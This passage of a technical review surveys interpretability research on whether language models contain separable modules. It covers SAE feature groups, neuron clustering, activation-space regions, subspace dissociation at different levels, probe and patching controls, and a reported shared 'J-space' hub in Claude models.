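| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The relations in the verb task were synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form and first letter. Switching the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suspect that attention heads handle these relations, so SAE features would capture them poorly. In the country task, changing only the most important feature for each concept or relation succeeded in 83%, 83% and 75% of cases, so the groups helped but weren't essential.

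Removing a module should also do little harm to the model's other abilities. When the features for particular country facts were switched off, the model still answered questions about other country facts and verbs with 100% accuracy, and translated words with 93% accuracy. Switching off the groups of verb features did far more damage, lowering accuracy to 73% on countries, 64% on translation and 63% on verb questions other than those whose features were removed.

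The grouping is less informative than it looks, because two features that are active only on the word "China" in a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. The method will therefore group together most of the features specific to that word in any model that carries information about a token from layer to layer. Dropping common features also removes the ones most likely to be shared between tasks. When Deng and colleagues switched those off in early experiments, the model's output became incoherent, much as models collapsed without their keystone neurons.

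The search also used labels. Deng and colleagues chose prompts with a known concept and relation, then picked the group for each by hand, partly based on how the model's answers changed when they removed it. For translation and verbs, they had to combine several groups. But none of these choices guaranteed that amplifying Nigeria's features would produce correct facts about Nigeria in a prompt about China, so the steering results are much stronger evidence than the groups alone.

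### One module for every neuron

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CRATE, divided all the MLP neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into modules. They sorted neurons and texts at the same time, so that each module consists of a set of neurons and the texts on which those neurons are unusually active. For K modules, where module k has nₖ neurons and mₖ texts, they maximised the product of two quantities:

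- the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module, in standard deviations from the neuron's usual level
- a balance score, K / (1/(n₁m₁) + … + 1/(n_K m_K))

The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron to the module where it raises the product most, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

The balance score strongly favors modules of similar size. The score is 2,500 when two modules each have 50 neurons and 50 texts, but only 198 when one has 90 of each and the other has 10. The average activation in the uneven split would have to be almost 13 times as high to make up for the difference. A model whose real modules had very different sizes would therefore appear more evenly divided than it is.

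In the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, neurons were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's texts, compared with 0.64 for k-means clustering. So even the best modules were only moderately specific to certain texts. Yu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the type of text from only the ten modules' average activity. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for k-means modules and 14% for guessing. A language model gave the modules' most typical texts labels such as programming, mathematics and writing. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a programming module split into narrower ones when the researchers asked for 20 modules instead of ten.

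The modules here are "decoupled" because the method assigns each neuron to exactly one of them, so the results omit any second function a neuron has. Han and colleagues allowed overlap and found far more of it than chance would predict.

Yu and colleagues also used labels to choose their texts before the search began. They took equal numbers from seven categories, including coding, mathematics and translation, and left out any text that fitted more than one. Ordinary text mixes these categories much more, so a search on it might produce different modules. Shuffling each neuron's activations across texts and rerunning the algorithm would be a useful control, because sorting alone would make neurons look more active in their own modules. Yu and colleagues didn't test how removing a module affects the model, so their results show which neurons are more active on which texts, but not whether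 the modules have separate functions.

### Lobes of related features

Neurons or features that fire together might also be close together in activation space. *The Geometry of Concepts* tested this in 2024 with about 16,000 SAE features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers counted how often each pair of features fired within the same 256 tokens and clustered the features on these counts, without using their directions. With two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for longer texts such as scientific papers.

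Features in the same cluster also tended to point in similar directions, so the researchers called the clusters "lobes", after the lobes of the brain. The lobes matched clusters based only on direction 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did. A classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction 74 standard deviations better than from random directions.

Such numbers rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how separate the lobes are. With 16,000 features, even a weak tendency can be many standard deviations from chance. A lobe also doesn't have to be a separate subspace. In a plane, arrows that point roughly north and arrows that point roughly east form two clear groups, yet each group spans the whole plane. Erasing the span of one lobe could therefore erase the other too.

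The researchers did not establish what causes the lobes. Later experiments by Prieto and colleagues suggest that lobes may form because features that help predict each other can end up with similar directions. If so, the code lobe exists because code features occur together in text, and the model needn't have a separate mechanism for code.

### Regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that a direction or a neuron means roughly the same thing wherever it is active. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divided activation space into thousands of regions, each with its own directions. Their model, a mixture of factor analyzers, describes an activation x in region k as

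x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the region's centre, the ten columns of Wₖ are the main directions in which activations vary around it, and z gives the position along them. They fitted versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Here, one or a few regions, each with several dimensions, account for each activation, whereas in NDM every activation has a component in every block. These regions resemble the sparse dense subspaces that Ray and colleagues found in networks trained on sources that alternate.

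Some regions are narrow, such as one centered on the word "National", whose directions distinguish sports leagues from government committees. Others cover a broad theme, such as film genres. Neighboring regions often share a theme. Of 670 regions that Shafran and colleagues checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors, and 20% shared a theme with all three. A concept such as emotion can therefore span many regions, which makes a single region a poor candidate for a module.

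Shafran and colleagues tested the regions by using them to change facts inside the models, such as the continent a model associates with a place. In Gemma, changes made with the regions succeeded 86% of the time for continents and 60% for countries, compared with 72% and 56% for SAE features. A method that learned its subspace from labelled examples reached 84% and 68%. The regions and SAEs also needed labels, but only to choose which of their existing parts to change.

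They then repeated the test using only the regions' centres. The results for continents, countries and languages hardly changed, but on multiple-choice questions, where the variable was the position of the correct answer, success fell from 80% to 39%. Facts about a place therefore seem to depend mostly on which region an activation is in, while the position of an answer depends on where the activation lies within the region, a difference that the method did not require.

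The number of regions is less informative, because Shafran and colleagues fixed it in advance, along with the ten directions per region. If a layer had three independent blocks, and activations formed 20 clusters within each, the clusters could combine in 8,000 ways. A mixture could give each combination its own region, although the 60 clusters would be enough to describe them all. Neighboring regions would often share a theme because they differed in only one block. NDM and the mixture could both fit such a layer well, so the success of one isn't evidence against the other.

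The kind of region depended on both the model and the settings. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow and tied to particular words, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture, such as how each model normalises its activations, may partly explain this.

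## Modularity that appears only after rotating the activations

Each search for modules so far covered one level, such as single neurons, rotated blocks or regions. Saha and colleagues compare levels by choosing two functions, such as grammar and meaning, and asking how much they have to transform a network's activations before the two separate. In the two-neuron example, a rotation was enough. They tested recurrent networks, vision models and language models, and their evidence is much stronger for the recurrent networks than for the language models.

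### Three kinds of map

Saha and colleagues multiply each activation h by a square matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks of coordinates. One block is for function A, one is for function B, and a residual block holds everything else. The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

- **Unit level:** Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal level:** Q is a rotation, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to each other.
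- **Linear level:** Q is any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number, so the subspaces can also meet at other angles.

The condition number of Q is the largest factor by which Q stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a rotation. Suppose a network stores a and b along directions 60 degrees apart, so that h₁ = a + b/2 and h₂ = (√3/2)b. No rotation can give a and b separate coordinates, but the linear map a = h₁ − h₂/√3, b = 2h₂/√3 does, with a condition number of about 1.7. If the directions were only 5 degrees apart, the condition number would be about 23, because the map would have to magnify the small difference between the directions. Without a limit on the condition number, a map could magnify differences too small for the network to use.

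Reorderings are a special case of rotations (if one counts reflections), and rotations are a special case of invertible maps. A more flexible level should therefore never score worse if the search works well, so a rising score alone is not a discovery. The level at which the separation first appears and the size of that separation are more important.

### Recurrent networks

The most direct test used recurrent networks of 256 units, each trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, while another requires a different computation, reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

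Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear readouts, so that each block contained enough information to produce the correct output for its own task. This objective doesn't require a block to be useless for the other task, so it doesn't guarantee a double dissociation. They then ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, and converted the result back to ordinary activations with Q⁻¹. Their dissociation score is

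(smaller of the two intended drops) − (larger of the two unintended drops),

or zero if this is negative. An intended drop is the accuracy lost on the task whose block they removed, and an unintended drop is the accuracy lost on the other task. A positive score means a double dissociation.

The result depended on the activation function. In networks with tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1, the score was 0.00 when the researchers assigned neurons to tasks by how much their activity varied in each. The best reordering they found by training scored 0.08, a rotation 0.37 and a linear map 0.47. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the score was already 0.59 for single neurons and rose to 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with a linear map. About 74% of the softplus neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 30% of the tanh neurons.

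The training procedure favoured the more flexible levels. The search for a rotation started from the ranking of neurons, the search for a linear map started from the learned rotation, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best estimated dissociation. This advantage could explain small improvements from one level to the next, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.08 to 0.37.

In a second experiment, ten tanh networks saw noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal told them which of the two to report. Here even a rotation left the score near zero, and only a linear map separated the functions. The average accuracies were:

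| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Subtracting the larger unintended drop (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives a score of 0.28. This is higher than it sounds, because even a perfect lesion would lower accuracy by only about 37 points, to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the residual block lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the networks also depended on something outside the two modules.

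A direction in these networks can also predict a variable well even though the network barely uses it. Linear regression found one direction that predicted motion strength well (R² = 0.77) and another that predicted colour about equally well (0.76). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The subspaces whose removal mattered had about 15 dimensions each.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

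For language models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on 3,900 sentences with two partners each. One partner was a paraphrase. The other, written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the same grammatical template but different content. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" shares a template with "Artists paint through brushes in their hands when creating". For the syntax block, the loss on a sentence x was

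−log( exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, xⱼ)/τ) ),

where s measures similarity within the block, x⁺ is the partner with the same template, the xⱼ are other sentences, and τ is a constant that controls how much the closest of them count. This pulls sentences with the same template together. The loss for the semantics block does the same for paraphrases.

The test used 627 new sentences. In the syntax test, a block had to pick out one sentence with the same template from among 70 paraphrases, and in the semantics test it had to pick out one paraphrase from among 70 sentences with the same template. Syntax selectivity is

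(syntax block's accuracy − semantics block's accuracy) / (syntax block's accuracy)

on the syntax test, and semantics selectivity is the reverse on the semantics test. A syntax selectivity of 0.94 means that the semantics block found the right sentence only about one-sixteenth as often as the syntax block did. When only the nearest neighbour counted, the results were:

| Model | Syntax: reordering | Syntax: rotation | Syntax: linear map | Semantics: reordering | Semantics: rotation | Semantics: linear map |
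|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The paper's main text attributes the Pythia 410M results to GPT-2 XL, but its appendix lists both models and resolves the discrepancy. The pattern is similar in all three. Reordering coordinates separates syntax from semantics poorly or not at all, and most of the improvement comes from rotating the activations.

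The poor results for reordering provide little evidence about neurons, because the activations came from the residual stream after the next-to-last layer, where functions would rarely line up with single coordinates even if every MLP neuron served only one function. The results are therefore compatible with the partly specialised MLP neurons that Han and colleagues found in much larger models.

The step from a rotation to a linear map is also hard to interpret. Stretching the coordinates within a block doesn't affect an ablation, which sets the whole block to zero, but it does change how much each coordinate counts towards similarity in a search for similar sentences. A linear map could therefore do better than a rotation in the search by giving more weight to useful coordinates, even if the syntax and semantics subspaces were exactly orthogonal.

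The main limitation is that Saha and colleagues didn't remove either block from a running language model. They tested only whether a block places similar sentences close together, which is closer to probing than to ablation and is nearly what they had trained the block to do. They also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, an average that a language model never computes itself. The high scores show that a linear map can read syntax and meaning from largely different directions and that this generalises to new sentences, but not that the model would keep one ability if it lost the other. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and call behavioural tests a natural next step.

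It's also unclear how much grammar the syntax block represents. The two example sentences share "through", "their" and "when", so a block that encoded only such function words could match them. Saha and colleagues found that sentences with the same template rarely had the same token in the same position. But averaging over tokens removes much of the information about position, so shared words could help match sentences even when the words are in different positions.

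In most of the vision models tested, linear maps similarly separated what an image shows from its artistic style, while reordering neurons usually achieved little. The main exception was the ResNet family, in which even a linear map separated the two poorly.

### What random labels can rule out

A flexible map might also find a separation that comes more from the map than from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this problem in probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from a list of 45 parts of speech, and trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

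| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was almost as good at random labels as at real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe learned most of the random labels, because the activations identify the word. The control can also change comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy on real labels than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the difference in accuracy between real and random labels was larger in the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

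Random labels aren't a perfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they give each word a single label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control may therefore be a trivial memory task that doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.5% on random labels, which would make it look unselective, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

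Limiting a map to linear functions reduces the risk that it will fit an explanation the network doesn't support. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can always match a network's activations perfectly to a proposed explanation. With nonlinear maps, patches produced the predicted answer more than 80% of the time in networks with random weights. Saha and colleagues use only linear maps, but in some of their vision experiments the condition number reached about 10,000, so a few of these maps stretched some directions thousands of times more than others.

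They also ran two controls in the motion-and-colour networks. The learned maps averaged 0.26 in this comparison, while random maps with exactly the same stretching factors averaged 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.01. The maps' flexibility alone therefore doesn't produce the dissociation. The method didn't separate tasks that shared a core computation, such as comparing stimuli with and without a delay. No linear map scored above about 0.05 on those pairs.

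When the content and style labels were shuffled, the blocks in a vision model showed almost no selectivity. This control is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's. In theirs, a word keeps its random label in new sentences, so a probe can do well on those sentences by memorising. Shuffled image labels contain no information about new images, so almost any method should score near chance. A better control tested whether the method would separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed. The content determines the digit, so the two can't be fully independent, and the method failed to separate them, as expected.

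Saha and colleagues report none of these controls for language models. A useful control would train a "syntax" block on sentences that match only in length or function words. If this block scored about as well as the original on the syntax test, the original score would be weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

### When patching misleads

Behavioural tests are stronger evidence than probes, but they can mislead researchers who search for the subspace with the largest effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network whose three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x) for an input x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first also contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always zero.

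Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the diagonal between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Patching the third unit alone has the same effect on the output. The diagonal patch works by pushing the dormant second unit to 2, a value it never normally takes, so the diagonal only appears to carry the signal.

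Ablation is vulnerable to the same problem. Setting the component along the diagonal to zero changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is always zero. A researcher who saw only this result would conclude that the network needs the diagonal to transmit x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer. The variable was the order in which the two names appeared. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where more than 100% means that it preferred the wrong name on average:

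| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Directions like this one are easy to find in the block because it has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on its output. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking the result with other experiments.

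### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion also rejects a genuine explanation. In the toy network, the third unit carries the signal, but part of its direction lies in the space of directions that don't affect the output, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion too. Wu and colleagues regard such cases as facts about the geometry of a network's representations.

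Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because several such components together could change it. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may just make the model return the other prompt's answer, and may not work for any other fact.

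Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units can make the diagonal look like the genuine direction, and that the MLP block could contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They think the second possibility is unlikely, partly because illusory directions also appear with random weights. The random-weight result is a strong reason not to treat a successful patch as evidence of what the block learned, whether or not one calls it an illusion.

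Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching one part shifts the answer by +5 and patching the rest shifts it by −3, patching the whole activation shifts it by only +2. A method that rewards large effects will choose the first part and ignore the rest.

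In six small language models, DAS directions had significantly larger effects than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the effect of the whole activation, so the excess came mainly from the training objective. Control tasks can't replace this comparison because they correct the score for a whole task, not for a particular location.

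But the comparison doesn't detect every illusion. In the toy network, patching the diagonal has the same effect as patching all three units. The comparison also casts doubt on a residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, because patching that direction has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). An unusually large effect is a reason to distrust the measured size, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the direction.

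The recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues are less exposed to these problems than DAS. The researchers trained each block to contain enough information for its task, not to cause as much damage as possible when removed, although their choice of checkpoints did favour larger drops. The network's state is also a bottleneck for everything the network remembers. Removing a block at the linear level can still produce activations the network never normally has, especially if the subspaces are nearly parallel. But the other task lost less than four points in the motion-and-colour networks, so the damage was clearly selective.

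## A small set of directions used for many kinds of reasoning

A model made of separate modules would still need a way to share results between them. If one part works out that a passage is about France, other parts may need that result to name the capital, the language or the currency. Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, report that Claude models hold many such results along a small set of directions that much of the network writes to and reads from. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's specialised processors share information through a common hub of limited capacity, and that people are conscious of what the hub contains. They tested for the hub, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

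### Turning small changes into words

The search starts from a simple measurement: if the residual stream changes slightly at some layer, how does the model's later output change? For a token at position t and layer ℓ, the answer is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each coordinate of the final layer's vector changes with each coordinate of h at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 passages of text, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

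J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The model's own output matrix, W_U, turns a final-layer vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The product W_U J_ℓ therefore has one row per token, and each row is a direction at layer ℓ that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. These directions are the lens vectors. To read an activation h, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) calculates

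softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

Averaging matters because a change can have many effects in a single context. Suppose a small push along some direction makes "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a description of an attic, but makes "spider" more likely later in both. The average keeps the effect on "spider" and dilutes the other two.

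The older logit lens applies W_U directly to h, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. It agrees with the J-lens in late layers but gives mostly meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns a map that predicts the model's final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying the planet Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" almost throughout.

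### A union of cones

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors can span the whole stream, and almost any activation is a weighted sum of enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity. A point belongs to it if it is a sum of at most k lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually no more than 25.

Despite its name, the J-space is a union of cones, not a linear subspace. Each choice of k tokens gives one k-dimensional cone, made up of all the combinations of their lens vectors with nonnegative weights. With two tokens, the cone is the wedge between their vectors. Reversing the sign of a point generally takes it outside the J-space, and so does adding two points that each use 25 different tokens. The shape resembles the union of subspaces that superposition would produce, except that no weight can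 be negative.

The researchers arrived at the limit of 25 by rebuilding activations from more and more lens vectors until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the first third of the network, they reached that point almost immediately. In a band from about 38% to 92% of the way through, it took about 25 vectors at a typical position. Those vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activations' variance than the same number of random directions did. In the final layers, the lens mostly shows the next token.

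The number 25 overstates how many ideas are present. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them ranked in the lens's top 25 anywhere in the band, and one or two at a single layer. When every word was an animal, nearly all 80 animals on the list appeared once the model had read the first few, including ones it hadn't read yet. The lens was apparently showing the category "animals" through its members. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary Anthropic invited from two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, makes a similar point about redundant tokens.

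The start of the band could be an artefact of the lens, which may work badly in layers far from the output. To check this without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the blend. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. Something does change at that depth, but the part of the activation outside the J-space also showed the jump, only slightly later, so the jump is weak evidence that the J-space in particular works as a hub.

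### Swapping one concept for another

The main causal test exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If v_s and v_t are the lens vectors for the original and replacement concepts, and V = [v_s v_t], the activation's coordinates along them are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The swap is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. If an activation has coordinates 3 for "soccer" and 0.2 for "rugby", the swap makes them 0.2 and 3. Sonnet 4.5, asked to think of a sport and name it, answered "Soccer", and after this swap it answered "Rugby".

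This result partly follows from the method, since the lens picks out directions that make the model produce particular words. A more informative test starts with a direction found in another way. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a sum of 16 lens vectors (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

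They ran a similar test on reasoning, with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. They found a direction for each unspoken concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15% of that direction's variance.

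| Test | Lens vectors for the words | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item: replacement reaches the top five outputs | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions: replacement's answer becomes the top output | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The small J-space part therefore had a much larger effect than the rest of the concept's representation. But in the naming test, the researchers rescaled both parts to the same length. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is normally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Rescaling made it nearly four times as large relative to the rest as it normally is. The 59% and 5% are the effects of equally large changes, so they don't measure how much each part contributes in an ordinary activation.

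The remainder also had a sizeable effect of its own in two-step questions. Gurnee and colleagues think the remainder works by changing the J-space in later layers, because the effect nearly disappeared when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values. This is plausible, but holding those coordinates fixed also preserves "spider". Later layers therefore receive evidence for both animals, and the original one could determine the answer even if the remainder normally had a direct effect.

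Swapping the unspoken concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, such as "eight". This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "eight", so that swapping the animal also swaps the answer. If that were the case, both swaps should work at the same depth. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

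Arithmetic is a more detailed example. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 changed the top prediction to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced, so these vectors do more than push the model towards a particular output. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result entering.

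### One direction, many readers

If these directions form a shared hub, different circuits should be able to use the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the vector for "France" with the vector for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model gave the corresponding fact about China each time, although the swap contained no information about which fact was needed.

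They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each. The replacement's answer became the top output in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Nearly all of this success at normal strength came from some kinds of concept:

| Kind of concept | Successful swaps at normal strength |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
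| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Swaps usually failed when the lens vector for the original concept was only weakly active before the swap. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that don't match their tokens. Either way, the evidence for a hub is strong for countries and much weaker for some other concepts.

The model's weights also suggest that many components use the lens vectors. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified these vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but did not amplify the directions that individual neurons write to. The researchers also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of lens vectors and neuron directions. A lens vector was the best match for 60 to 65% of neurons in the band, compared with about 15% in earlier layers.

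Attention heads carry J-space contents from one token to another, some much more faithfully than others. Removing the most faithful 1% changed the predicted next token at 5% of positions, against 2% for random heads. But when the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked whether it noticed one, removing these heads reduced how often it named the concept from 54% to 9%. Moving J-space contents between tokens therefore depends partly on a few specialised heads, although the J-space has no neurons of its own.

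In another invited commentary, *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) point out a selection effect. The lens selects directions that have a large influence on later layers, so it isn't surprising that later layers respond strongly to them. Different vectors could also produce their large effects through unrelated mechanisms. The country swaps are harder to explain this way, because how the answer changed depended on the question.

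### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether everything Sonnet 4.5 does depends on the J-space. They gave it passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the lens vector for the language while the model read the question. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

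A model also has to track line length to know where to break a line. Across 11 passages, numbers almost never appeared in the lens while the model continued the text, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

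The model therefore seems to hold some information in two forms, one for routine text prediction and one for reporting or further reasoning. In another experiment that supports this, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The instruction strongly activated the lens vector for "python". They also used a probe for programming language, with its J-space part removed. The instruction barely affected this probe, while real Python code affected it strongly. They found similar results for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation.

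These experiments compare tasks that use the same information, so they are better controlled than experiments that compare an easy task with a hard one. But they show only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be a change outside the J-space that made the model continue a Spanish passage in French while still reporting that the passage was in Spanish.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any of the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't simply prevent the model from giving its answer. In the strongest of three versions, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, while most predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

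In tests on 14 tasks, the heaviest version had almost no effect on sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, finding the odd one out, multiple-choice knowledge questions, or finding answers in a passage. Sonnet 4.5's performance fell far below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, open trivia questions and writing sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems held up much better when it could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to keep the written results in the J-space.

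This division between automatic and flexible tasks is less clear than the result of the language experiment. Most of the tasks the model could still do need only a label, a choice or a copied phrase, while many of those it failed need longer answers. The exemption for likely outputs covered only the next token, but lens vectors also represent words the model may produce later. Suppressing those vectors could ruin a sonnet by removing a rhyme planned for the end of the line, even if the model's reasoning were otherwise intact.

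In a smaller experiment, concept vectors played different roles at different depths. The model read sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for "France", and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early part of the band had almost no effect on naming the country, but when the model had to name a different one, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Removing the vector later made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. These results resemble a double dissociation between early and late layers, though the later result is partly automatic, because anything that makes "France" harder to say also makes it easier to avoid.

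### A hub and modules in the same model

The J-space is a hub used for capitals, currencies, poems and arithmetic, unlike a module reserved for one of them. It is sparse, since only a few lens vectors are active at a time, but damaging it affects many skills at once. The keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found also mattered for many skills, but removing them made models collapse completely, whereas a model with its J-space suppressed still writes fluently.

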